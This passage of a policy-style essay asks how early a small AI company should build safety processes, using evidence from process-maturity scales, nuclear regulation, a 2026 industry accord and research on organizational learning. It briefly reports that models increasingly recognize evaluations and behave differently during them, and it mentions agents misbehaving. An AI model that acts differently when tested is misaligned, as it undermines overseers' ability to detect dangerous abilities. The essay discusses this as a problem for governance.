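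The same article lists security lapses from 2026 that show how far a company's security practices can differ from its written policies. In April, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company launched a program restricting the model to selected organizations. Nobody reported that the model's weights were stolen, and gaining access to a model is much less serious than stealing a copy of it. Still, a company needs reliable control over its contractors' access before it turns to defending against foreign spies.

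The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that the defenses work, because few capable attackers may have tried and a company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet.

Anthropic's own plans raise doubts about the 2028 target. Its published safety roadmap has dated goals, including a study of unconventional ways to reach very high security. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the first phase of that study from May 15 to September 30 so that the people involved could work on a broader set of security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The task force's design depends on such a network. Both could be right if the network is ready in late 2028, but that leaves little room for delay.

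Even the middle security levels may take a small company a long time to reach. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, described start-ups that do frontier research with fewer than 30 employees. Someone had told him that such a company might have to stop all other work and move its whole team onto security to reach the required level. The lead time for a company like that depends mostly on how many people it can spare. If Hollin needs 60 months of engineers' time to reach SL3, ten engineers could in principle finish in six months, but the two it can probably spare would take two and a half years.

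### How fast software companies improve

Software engineering has some of the few large datasets on how long organizations take to improve a process. The Software Engineering Institute, a research center sponsored by the US Department of Defense, developed a five-level scale of process maturity. At level 1, a project succeeds because talented people rescue it. At level 2, managers plan and track each project well enough to repeat a success. At level 3, the whole organization uses a common process. The top two levels add measurement and continuous improvement.

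At level 1, Hollin would have one gifted tester who finds the worst bugs when she has time. At level 2, it would run the tests before every release, even with a deadline approaching. At level 3, a new employee could run them from the company's written method after the tester had left.

The institute tracked how long organizations took to move up its scale. Knowledge (XXG)'s encyclopedia entry *Capability Maturity Model Integration* gives medians, counting from 1987, of 23 months from level 1 to level 2 and another 20 months to level 3. After the institute released a new version of the scale, called CMMI, the medians were five months to level 2 and another 21 months to level 3.

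Much of the drop from 23 months to five may come from a change in which organizations were moving up the levels. Many of the later organizations had probably already spent years working under the old scale. The Software Engineering Institute's *Process Maturity Profile* (2005) found that early results under CMMI were more mature than early results under its predecessor. So 23 months is probably the better guide for a company starting from nothing. The time needed to move from level 2 to level 3 hardly changed, which suggests that getting a whole organization to work the same way takes most of two years even for experienced companies.

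Hollin's start date depends on which estimate of build time it uses. In the timing model, its safety process should be ready by month 14.4. If the process takes five months to build, Hollin can wait 9.4 months before starting. If it takes 23 months, Hollin should have started 8.6 months ago.

Individual companies can be much slower. *From Anarchy to Optimizing* reports that Lockheed took five years to get from level 1 to level 3. PMI's *Theory to practice* warns that senior managers often run out of patience and money before processes mature, as the capability trap would predict. The same paper describes a technique for reaching level 3 faster, so at least some of the usual time is avoidable.

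A maturity level also doesn't prove that a process works. Appraisers check whether an organization follows certain practices. A company could follow all of them and still ship dangerous software, just as Hollin could run a hacking test before every release and always run it badly.

The Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, comes closer to AI safety because it surveys the groups that companies set up to make their software secure. The first survey, in 2009, covered nine companies whose groups were on average more than five years old. Ten years later it covered 122 companies, and the average age was about four and a half years. The average fell because companies with new groups had joined the survey. A group's age is therefore little guide to how long it took to become useful. BSIMM counts the activities that a company carries out, such as code review and security training, and doesn't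 measure how hard its software is to attack.

### Companies missing from the figures

All these numbers come from organizations that chose to be measured. In the institute's 2005 data, only 3.5% of the 782 reporting organizations were at level 1, and 19% were at level 5. The software industry as a whole can't have looked like that. An organization that expects a poor result has little reason to pay for an appraisal or to report it, and the institute warned that its figures didn't represent everyone using the scale.

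The medians also leave out organizations that gave up. Suppose ten companies start at level 1. Three reach level 2, after 12, 18 and 24 months, and the other seven quit. The median time for those three is 18 months, but only two of the ten companies, not half, reached level 2 within that time. Published medians are probably too optimistic for this reason.

An opposite bias makes the recorded times too long. A company may reach level 2 in March but not have it confirmed until its next appraisal in December, so the statistics would include nine extra months. The medians alone don't show which bias is larger.

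The owners of a scale also have reasons to make it look good. The CMMI Institute owns the CMMI trademark and is about to release a version of the scale for AI. Its *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) says that organizations using CMMI achieved 92% of their goals, based on more than 24,000 appraisals over six years. But companies that pay for appraisals are probably better run than average, and a goal that a company sets for itself can be easy.

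The 2005 data are somewhat encouraging for a company of Hollin's size. About 70% of units with 25 or fewer people were at level 2, so small teams can establish a repeatable process. However, few of these units had reached level 3, and the weakest small teams presumably never reported.

AI companies that publish safety timelines are an even more selective group. Anthropic's four-and-a-half-month delay is public because Anthropic had published a date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have made no public security commitments. A sub-frontier developer that estimates its lead time from published roadmaps is comparing itself with rich companies that were confident enough to publish.

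### A regulator founded 11 years early

Countries that want their first nuclear power plant have to build institutions for a hazard that doesn't exist there yet, much like a company that has never trained a dangerous model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises them to work through three phases. The first ends when the country knows enough to decide whether it wants nuclear power, the second when it is ready to invite bids for a plant, and the third when it is ready to start and operate one. In every phase the country has to make progress on 19 issues, including law, staffing, emergency planning and waste. The IAEA expects the whole effort to take about 10 to 15 years.

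The United Arab Emirates published its nuclear policy in April 2008 and founded its regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, in September 2009. The regulator licensed construction of the first reactors in July 2012 and issued the first operating license in February 2020. The first reactor started up that August, nearly 11 years after the country founded the regulator.

The regulator made its first major licensing decision less than three years after it was founded. It spent most of the 11 years overseeing construction, which would have taken a long time however quickly the regulator had learned its job, so people who favor building early can't use this case as proof that a safety institution needs a decade. The regulator also got a head start by hiring experienced foreigners, including a former senior official of the American nuclear regulator as its first director general.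 Three years is a better estimate than 11 of how long a well-funded new regulator needs before it can make a serious decision, though the timing doesn't show how good that decision was.

The operator originally planned to start the first reactor in 2017 but postponed it, saying it needed time for international assessments and for its staff to become more proficient. The country had money, a nearly finished plant, a regulator and a complete set of rules, but the staff still weren't ready. An AI company would be in a similar position if it had a finished model and a published safety framework, but its testers had never run the tests.

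The IAEA's milestones depend on what the country is about to do rather than on dates. Hollin could copy this at a much smaller scale. Before it trains a larger model, it would need a working test suite and controls on the weights. Before it sells the model to hospitals, it would need a committee that had already reviewed a release, and an incident channel that nurses had used. If Hollin sped up its plans, these requirements would come due sooner too. If it instead promised to finish them by the end of 2028, the model might arrive first.

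### Four weeks to form a team

The fastest case on record so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

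The accord set no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They had four weeks for the first set of tasks and another month for the rest. The last column below is a judgment about what would count as evidence that each part works.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to | What would show that it works |
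|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team finds a serious problem and the company changes its plans |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor finds something the company didn't know, and the company fixes it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The company meets the dates in it |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The controls stop a model that tries to get around them |
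| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | The committee rejects or delays something |

A company can do everything in the middle column within the deadlines. It can form a team by giving existing staff a new title, and most of these companies already employ people who test models. It can hire an auditor by signing a contract. Minimum standards take longer to write if engineers have to agree on them, but two months is enough for a first version.

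The companies can't produce most of the evidence in the last column by then. An auditor who signs a contract on December 31 has a month before the board committee is due to meet. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is due to last four months, so the committee will probably review compliance before the auditor has found much. The companies also didn't agree on a date by which the auditors must finish. The minimum standards are the exception. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and a company could test that in days by telling a model to break the controls.

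The accord also lacks the means of enforcement that older security rules relied on. It is voluntary, so the main penalty for missing a deadline is embarrassment. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that such systems need capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and a means of enforcement, and that companies comply less when any of these is weak. The accord has a task force and auditors, and will have requirements once the companies write them.

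Even so, the deadlines are evidence against the claim that every safety process takes years. Painter said he had seen published frameworks lead companies to hire security and safety staff they otherwise wouldn't have hired, and a deadline four weeks away may do the same. That doesn't mean Hollin could build the same processes in four weeks, because the six signatories are among the richest companies in the world and several started with years of safety work behind them. In four weeks Hollin could name its accountable officer, book a security firm and decide which public tests to run, but it wouldn't find out whether any of this worked until its next difficult release.

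### Whether AI shortens the wait

If AI can write software in hours that used to take engineers weeks, it might also shorten the time needed to build a safety process. Anthropic is counting on this. According to its roadmap, it hopes by January 1, 2027 to have a largely automated method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, and a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help. If these tools work and Anthropic or its imitators sell them, Hollin could have the equivalent of a large red team without hiring one.

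So far these are goals. Comparing how long the same process took to build with and without AI would be a better test. The delay to Anthropic's long-term security study suggests that AI may not speed up this work much. Few companies have better access to AI, yet in May 2026 Anthropic still had to choose which security work its staff would do first. Models have improved since then, so the delay is only modest evidence about 2027.

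AI should help most with reading and writing, such as creating test questions, searching logs and repairing insecure code. It helps much less with pouring concrete, getting chips from a factory or persuading engineers to report their own mistakes. If a 20-month build consisted of 12 months of software work followed by eight months of vetting and construction, and AI cut the software work to three months, the build would still take 11 months. Doing both at once would still take eight. As AI improves, the slow physical and human parts will make up more of the lead time, and Stein-Perlman wants companies to start those parts now.

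A release committee could also mature faster if AI lets Hollin release six models a year instead of two, because the committee would get three times as much practice. But it would have only a third of the time to consider each model.

Attackers have the same tools. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that took two weeks to install security updates was reasonably safe from most new flaws in 2022, but the same routine would now leave it exposed for most of those two weeks.

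The list of things to protect is also growing. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed another set of levels for the know-how behind AI models, which someone can give away in a short conversation. Thiergart and colleagues' draft leaves specific defenses against a company's own misaligned models to later versions. A company that started building SL5 in 2026 may therefore have met an outdated standard by 2029.

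## What safety-critical industries learn before and after accidents

Hollin's staff could spend two years building safety processes without seeing a dangerous model. That time helps only if they learn something they can use later. Most research on how organizations learn safety is about airlines, railroads, hospitals, drug makers and space agencies. They learned much of what they know about safety from accidents, and a company with weak models may not have had any.

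### Preventing harm and recovering from it

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, with resilience, which means coping with unpredicted harms once they appear and learning from them. A hospital practices anticipation when it keeps two similar-looking drugs on separate shelves, and resilience when it quickly notices a poisoned patient, has the antidote ready and finds out what happened.

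Wildavsky favored anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it. Otherwise he leaned toward resilience, because people who guess wrong spend money on dangers that never arrive and have less left for the ones that do. He also objected to rules that forbid people to try anything until they have proved it safe, since people discover what is dangerous by trying things.

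Hollin can predict that its agent will sometimes enter a wrong dose, and it knows several ways to catch a wrong dose, so it should prevent as many of these errors as it can. It can't predict in 2027 what its 2029 model will be able to do, so Wildavsky's reasoning supports putting off detailed rules for that model.

But resilience still requires preparation, just as a hospital has to buy an antidote before a patient is poisoned. To recover from an agent breaking into another company's servers, Hollin would need to already have a system that logs the agent's actions, a way to shut the agent down and someone with the authority to do so.

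Resilience also works only if people can survive and correct their mistakes. Hollin can withdraw a model that is bad at arithmetic, but it can't take back stolen weights. A company has to rely on prevention for a harm like that, even if it predicts badly and doesn't know what works.

### When laboratory practice pays off

A company that practices on weak models assumes that what it learns in a safe setting will still apply in a dangerous one. Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, tested a similar assumption in the drug industry. A company can work out much of how to manufacture a new drug in the laboratory, which Pisano calls "learning-before-doing", or it can learn in the factory. He compared 23 development projects, some for traditional chemical drugs and some for biotechnology drugs.

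The chemical projects that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments tended to finish faster, but in biotechnology, more laboratory work didn't seem to save time. Pisano argues that chemists understood their processes well enough to learn in a laboratory what would happen in a factory. Biotechnology manufacturing was often more art than science, so people had to learn it in the factory.

Twenty-three projects are too few to rule out a modest benefit in biotechnology, and Pisano measured speed, not safety. His distinction between chemical drugs and biotechnology is still useful for sorting the parts of a safety process. Weight security is mostly like the chemical drugs, because engineers understand why encryption works and it works the same way for weak and strong models. A company can therefore practice on worthless weights and expect most of the lessons to hold for valuable ones.

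Testing for dangerous abilities is more like biotechnology. Nobody has a theory that reliably predicts how a much stronger model will respond to a given test. Hollin's testers can use today's model to learn how to write clear tasks, find bugs in the test software and remove the restrictions that hide what a model can do, but they can't learn which prompts and tools will get the best performance from a model that doesn't exist yet.

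### Why failures teach more

In 2010 Madsen and Desai published a study of organizations that launch rockets into orbit. They compared how much past successes and past failures improved an organization's later launch record. Organizations learned more from failures, and those lessons faded more slowly. LITFL's *Learning from Failure*, a teaching page for doctors, cites this result but notes that few organizations consistently study their failures.

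*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews studies showing that past accidents on railroads, in mines and at airlines made later accidents less likely. The effect was strongest after accidents that were recent, costly or widely reported. Failures make people look for a cause, which they have less reason to do after a success because it usually confirms their existing practices.

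There are exceptions. In one study in the review, heart surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but they did learn from other surgeons' failures. Dahlin and colleagues suggest this is because surgeons attributed their own failures to bad luck but held other surgeons responsible for theirs.

Companies also learn more from some failures than from others. *Learning from Failures* (Anand et al., 2024) analyzed 7,984 recalls of drugs and medical devices by 108 American companies between 2000 and 2016. It used the text of each recall notice to separate design faults, which suggest the company didn't know enough, from process faults, which suggest somebody slipped up. Companies learned more from design faults, especially if they held many patents and spent heavily on research. In *Firms learn more from 'knowledge-gap' failures than mere 'slip-ups,' says study*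 (2024), Anand gave Boeing as a possible example of a company suffering because it had patched problems without exploring their causes.

This is discouraging for a company that hopes to learn safety from weak models' test results. If a model scores zero on every hacking test, the release committee has nothing to investigate or argue about.

Hollin does have more ordinary failures, however. Suppose its agent orders ten times the right dose because it misread a decimal point in a scanned chart. To handle this properly, someone has to report the error, save the logs, find the cause, test a fix and decide whether the hospitals should stop using the agent in the meantime. Hollin would need the same skills if a later agent broke into a server. It can practice them on errors that a pharmacist catches, as long as its engineers look for the cause and don't just add a line to the prompt.

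### Varied causes and hard cases

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier problems had varied causes later had fewer accidents. When similar things keep going wrong, people tend to settle on a simple explanation, such as pilot error, while varied causes force them to search more widely.

Simple explanations of accidents are often wrong. Dahlin and colleagues cite work by the sociologist Charles Perrow on industrial accidents. Investigators had attributed 70% to 80% of these accidents to operators' mistakes, but on re-examination the figure was 30% to 40%.

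The airlines that benefited from varied accident causes were mainly specialists. Generalist airlines, which have more complicated organizations, learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. Hollin is a specialist with 40 engineers, so it may learn more from a confusing failure than a giant company would. But it sells one product to one kind of customer, so its failures may not vary much.

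A study of British fertility clinics in the same review suggests that organizations can learn faster by taking on harder cases. Private clinics could choose patients with good chances of success, while public clinics had to take everyone. The public clinics failed more often at first but improved faster, and they got better at treating patients of every kind.

A company that runs only the tests its model is sure to pass is like the private clinics. Hollin could make its own cases harder. It could give the model extra tools, hire someone to attack the agent through patients' charts, or ask its testers to assess a stronger model that anyone can download. The last option is probably the best substitute for a dangerous model of its own. It costs little, and the testers would see abilities that Hollin's models don't have yet.

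### Near misses and rehearsals

Some failures are too rare or too severe for an organization to learn from a series of them. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), a mainly theoretical paper, March, Sproull and Tamuz suggested that organizations treat events that almost happened as evidence and simulate events that never happened. An airline that has never had a mid-air collision can study the occasions when two of its planes came too close, or work through hypothetical collisions.

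They also saw that a near miss is ambiguous. If a pilot swerves in time, the airline can conclude that collisions are a danger or that its pilots are good at avoiding them. If a pharmacist catches a tenfold dose from Hollin's agent before the patient gets it, the sales team can call this proof that the safety system works, and the testers can call it proof that the agent isn't safe. Both have a point, but Hollin will learn more if it investigates as though the patient had been harmed.

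The evidence on near misses is mixed. A study of American banks found that near failures taught other banks more than actual failures did. Banks that nearly failed could still explain what had gone wrong and show how they had recovered. But learning from air traffic controllers' near misses weakened when those incidents got more press attention, even though press coverage of train accidents had led railroads to invest more in safety. Dahlin and colleagues suggest this may be because outsiders find a near miss alarming, while insiders see a mistake that somebody corrected.

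A spurious success is a good outcome that follows a bad process by luck. A spurious failure is the reverse, such as a patient dying after a well-performed operation. Where either is common, people have trouble telling from results whether they are doing the right thing. This may help explain why trains have become much safer while hospitals have made little or no progress against harmful errors.

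An AI company with weak models will have many spurious successes. If Hollin's testers forget to turn off the hospital restrictions before a hacking test, a weak model will score near zero, just as it would have in a proper test, so the result won't show that they made a mistake. They could repeat the mistake for two years and then make it again when testing a model that can hack.

Hollin can reduce this problem by reviewing how its staff did the work, whatever the result. In one experiment that Dahlin and colleagues describe, people who had just succeeded at a task improved most if they then reviewed what they had done wrong rather than what they had done right. Israeli fighter crews review each mission by comparing their memories with footage from the aircraft's cameras, and often find that the two differ.

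The company can also rehearse by giving the release committee an invented report, a week before a launch, in which the new model breaks into a test network. The members would have to decide whether they believed it, whom to call and whether to delay. A committee that has approved ten harmless models in a row would at least have practiced handling a dangerous one. But the members would know that no real contract was at stake, and the report could include only dangers that somebody had already imagined.

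### How quickly lessons fade

Good practice is worth little if people forget it before they need it. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied shipyards that built Liberty ships, cargo ships the United States mass-produced during the Second World War. The shipyards got faster with practice, but the knowledge they gained faded quickly. The total number of ships a yard had built therefore greatly overstated its current knowledge.

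Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data from the original records in the National Archives. After allowing for changes in what the yards were building, he found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and perhaps none.

Suppose Hollin finishes a process 24 months before it needs it and nobody uses it in between. If the staff lose 25% of their know-how each month, about a thousandth will be left. If they lose 1% a month, 79% will be left. Both rates are invented, and building ships isn't much like testing models, but the case for starting early depends heavily on how fast know-how fades, which researchers haven't settled even for a famous example.

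Argote and colleagues also found that yards that started later were more productive than early ones, presumably because they could copy what others had worked out. But once a yard was in production, it no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards learned. If AI companies are similar, Hollin can gain a lot by copying the leaders when it first sets up a process, but after that it will have to learn mostly on its own.

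Attention to safety also fades, and the evidence for this is more consistent. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) draws on NASA's two space shuttle disasters, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, to explain why organizations repeat serious errors, then tests the explanation on drug companies. Of the 146 companies studied, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw an unsafe drug, according to *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016).

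After a serious error, drug companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials. The caution then wore off, and other goals took priority and led to new errors. Staff turnover, new executives, reorganizations, pressure from investors and long periods without trouble all contributed. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at safety and at a competing goal.

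The study mostly measured where companies directed their effort, not how much harm they caused. But the pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants to build a safety process long before using it. Hollin would have a long period without trouble almost by design. During that time, its staff would turn over, it might get a new chief executive, and nobody would remember why the release committee was supposed to be difficult.

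The drug companies reacted to their errors, but the effect still wore off, which also weakens the case for waiting until an accident to build safety processes. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* presents a theoretical model in which the time an organization takes to respond to one error affects how well it learns in later cycles.

Some lessons last longer because people don't have to remember them. Dahlin and colleagues point out that safety gains can reverse unless an organization builds them into its routines or into equipment such as better brakes. Hollin's nearest equivalent is software that blocks a model's release until the committee has signed off and the hacking tests have run without restrictions. An engineer who had never heard of the policy would still have to follow it or ask someone to change the code.

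### What founders leave behind

Research on start-ups suggests that the structure a company begins with can last much longer than individual lessons. Setting up processes in a company's first years may therefore be useful even if the company later forgets much of what it learns.

In *The Road Taken* (1996), Baron, Burton and Hannan studied 100 young technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area. They asked founders how they had meant to organize work and sorted the answers into four main types. "Star" companies recruited elite talent and gave it freedom, "commitment" companies tried to be like a family, "engineering" companies relied on interesting projects and teamwork, and "factory" companies paid people to do as they were told.

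The type of founder helped predict how soon a company adopted 18 of 25 personnel practices, from background checks to written performance reviews, even after allowing for the company's industry, age and size. Companies also adopted most of these practices faster as they hired more people, and this growth mattered more than their age.

The closest parallel to appointing a safety officer is hiring the first full-time personnel manager. One company hired one as its fourth employee. Another grew past 300 people without one, and hired one only when the government withheld a major contract because the company hadn't complied with equal employment rules. Companies of the other three types hired personnel managers at a rate at least eight times that of factory companies. But the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant once Baron and colleagues accounted for the founder's business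 strategy, so that strategy may explain much of the difference.

In *Founding the Future*, a study of top management teams, Beckman and Burton (2008) found that companies that started with a narrow range of management roles were less likely to develop a complete set later. Founding teams with narrow experience also had trouble adding expertise they lacked. An AI company founded by five machine learning researchers may find it similarly hard to add a head of security who can overrule them.

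Changing a company's original management model can harm the company. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, found that more employees left companies whose management model had moved further from the founder's. The departures seemed to be concentrated among the longest-serving staff, and they slowed the companies' later growth. Moves toward formal rules and procedures were especially unpopular. The data don't show exactly when each company changed its model, so departures may sometimes have caused the change, though Baron and colleagues offer some evidence against this.

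One founder in that study had given her small company systems designed for a much larger one, and the company hadn't fully used some of them yet. Few employees left, but the company had also grown very little, so it was paying for systems meant for a size it might never reach. Advocates of building early and advocates of waiting could both cite her as an example.

A later study from the same project tracked more than 150 companies. Rigoglioso (2007), summarizing it for Stanford's business school, reports that companies were three times as likely to fail if they changed the founder's model. But start-ups that were bureaucratic from the beginning failed more often than star or commitment companies. The researchers thought that formal controls worked better in larger companies but that switching to them was dangerous. Companies often switched to cut costs, sometimes under pressure from investors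 during a cash crisis, so some were probably already in trouble.

None of this research is about safety, but it suggests that Hollin should decide early who can stop a release, because people who join later will accept that as part of how the company works. They may see the same rule as a betrayal if it is introduced after five years of launching whatever was ready. The failure rates are a reason to keep the early version small, such as one officer with a veto and a one-page policy.

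Persistence also preserves bad arrangements. *Building the iron cage* (Baron et al., 1999) found that companies with bureaucratic founders later built up more management and administration than similar companies did. If Hollin's first evaluation team reports to the head of sales, it may still report there when the company trains a dangerous model.

### Two theories of accidents

Two schools of thought about dangerous technology give different advice on building safety processes early. One, high-reliability theory, comes from researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. These organizations do dangerous work every day and have few disasters. Their staff treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, train constantly and, in an emergency, let the person who knows most decide,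 whatever their rank.

Such habits take a long time to develop, so the theory supports starting early. But the organizations it describes practice with the real hazard. A carrier's crew trains with the same jets it will fly in a war, while Hollin's testers would train on models that can't do what the testers are looking for. The researchers also chose organizations with good safety records, so it is hard to tell which habits made them safe.

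Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small failures combine in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that each step follows the last too quickly for people to intervene. Adding safety devices can make things worse, because each device is another part that can fail or confuse the operators. He thought society should give up a few technologies, including nuclear power.

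If Perrow is right, Hollin should make the product simpler and slower at the dangerous points, because more committees and alarms probably won't help much. For example, the agent could draft medication orders without being able to submit them, and it could run on a machine with no internet connection. These changes are easier to make early, before hospitals depend on an agent that submits orders by itself.

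The two theories conflict less for Hollin, a small company, than for a nuclear power plant, because Hollin can still change the design of its systems. It can loosen the coupling now and train its staff to notice small failures in the parts that remain tightly coupled. Perrow's warning becomes more important if Hollin later gives its agents more access to compete and relies on the safety team to handle the consequences.

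### What carries over when the model changes

An airliner stays in service for decades. If one crashes because of a faulty cargo door, hundreds of others may have the same fault, and repairing it will protect them for as long as they fly. Much of the improvement after airline accidents comes from fixing faults that would otherwise have recurred. An AI company, by contrast, replaces its product every few months, and the new one may be dangerous in ways the old one wasn't.

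As a rough illustration, suppose that after years of practice, Hollin's testers catch 90% of the kinds of fault they have seen and 30% of the kinds they haven't. If a tenth of the faults in the next model are new, they will catch 84% of all faults. If half are new, they will catch only 60%, even though their skill hasn't declined.

Findings that depend on a stable hazard are therefore the least useful to AI companies. For example, the learning curves from railroads and airlines don't mean Hollin can expect its accident rate to fall just because it has released many models. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Ten years without a crash is good evidence that an airliner is safe, but an AI company can infer very little about an agent that can hack from two years without a break-in by agents that couldn't. Wildavsky's preference for learning from mistakes is also hard to apply if the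 first serious mistake could be the theft of a model that someone can use for years.

The findings about people should carry over much better, because a new model doesn't change why an engineer hides a mistake or why a chief executive loses interest in safety after a quiet year. While its models are still weak, a company can learn to report errors, investigate them and accept delays. It can also give someone a veto before much money depends on the decision. It will need to keep using these arrangements on real failures, and rehearse any that real failures don't test, or staff may lose the habit.

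Unlike the first airlines, Hollin can also learn from richer companies that are making the same kind of product a few months ahead of it. American nuclear operators learn from one another's near misses through an industry body that they founded after the Three Mile Island accident. AI companies have no full equivalent yet, but OpenAI has published accounts of its agents' misbehavior, and Hollin can study them for free. The shipyards' experience suggests that Hollin won't benefit from these accounts automatically once its own process is running. One of its testers would need to read each account, check whether Hollin's agent misbehaves in the same way, and report the result to someone who can delay the next release.

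## When early process becomes compliance theater

Hollin's tester could read every one of those accounts and file a summary each month without anyone ever changing a launch as a result, and the safety process would then protect nobody. People who favor waiting suspect that much early safety work is like this, because staff who have no dangerous model to examine produce documents instead.

### Why organizations keep procedures that do nothing

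*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposed that one reason companies add departments, job titles and written rules is that lenders, courts, customers and governments expect a proper organization to have them. Having them makes a company look responsible, helps it attract money and makes it harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not they improve its work. The usual explanation is that complicated work needs coordination, but researchers who watched organizations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules and never carried out many decisions.

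These structures are easy to copy because professions and governments supply ready-made parts. A company that wants a safety framework can start from METR's free sample wording and appoint a committee of existing employees.

Rules can conflict with the work, since a general rule rarely fits every case and following it exactly can slow everyone down. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations often respond by decoupling, which means keeping the structure for outsiders to see while letting staff do the work however they can. Managers leave the details to professionals, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat and try to ignore cure rates. Trustees and accrediting agencies often go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is easier than inspecting the work.

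None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in such organizations mostly act in good faith, and that their good faith may even bring out their best effort. So a safety team's sincerity is poor evidence that its work does any good.

They expected decoupling to be most common where outsiders have trouble judging the output. A driver can tell whether a car works, but nobody can easily count the disasters that an AI company's evaluation team prevented. If the company's models are too weak to cause a disaster, even a good team prevents none. Their theory would therefore predict decoupling in early safety work, though they offered it for others to test and didn't measure how often decoupling happens.

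### Broken promises and useless ones

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling, a gap between policy and practice and a gap between practice and purpose. They thought the second was becoming more common, because outsiders increasingly check whether organizations follow their own rules.

Suppose Hollin, an AI firm, has a policy that its release committee must read the evaluation report before any launch. The sales team has promised three hospitals a new version on Tuesday, so it goes live that day, and the committee approves it on Thursday's call.

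In another hypothetical case, a company follows its safety process without achieving the purpose. Hollin requires a pharmacist to approve every medication order its agent drafts, and the logs contain an approval for each one. But each pharmacist gets 600 orders a shift and approves most within two seconds, which is too fast to notice a wrong dose.

An auditor could discover the late approval by comparing two dates, but would probably praise the pharmacists. To find the problem with their approvals, someone would have to slip wrong doses into the queue and count how many the pharmacists approved.

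Tests for dangerous abilities can fail in the same way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models have become more likely to recognize a test and behave differently during it. A company could therefore run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous ability. It would be complying with the letter of its promise, as Karnofsky warned, even if no one meant to cheat. This is a particular problem for a framework that relies on public benchmark scores, as xAI's does.

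### How safety work piles up

Rae and Provan (2019) distinguished "safety work", which organizations do to manage and demonstrate safety, from the "safety of work", which means preventing harm on the job. Filling in a hazard form is safety work, but it improves the safety of work only if it makes someone less likely to get hurt.

Researchers call safety work that adds nothing to safety "safety clutter". Rae and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2018, described how organizations create it by duplicating activities, applying rules where they don't matter (such as making office staff follow rules meant for field crews), or turning simple precautions into long procedures. Adding a task is also easier than removing one, because an accident gives people a reason to add tasks, but they rarely have occasion to ask which old ones still help.

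In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues looked for such clutter in the construction industry. They held three one-day discussions with 29 safety professionals, and a researcher then spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. Some of the clutter consisted of useful activities that companies had designed or delivered badly, for example by demanding too much of them. Other activities had little value however well people did them. A company that scraps everything its staff complain about could therefore remove some real protection.

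Clutter takes time away from controlling serious hazards, and finished paperwork can lead people to believe that someone has dealt with a hazard when nobody has. But as Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge, researchers haven't yet established that clutter causes serious injuries. Their study also describes what clutter looks like better than it measures how much there is.

Some research suggests that paperwork grows when a government makes companies responsible for their own safety systems and mainly checks that those systems exist. California's SB 53 is somewhat similar, since it lets large developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks.

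Starting early gives unnecessary paperwork more time to accumulate. Suppose Hollin adds a checklist after a dosing error in 2027, a quarterly report after a hospital asks for one, and a second checklist after a near miss in 2028. By 2029, its two testers could be spending three days a week on documents, just as the company trains a model that can hack.

### The chemical industry's velvet glove

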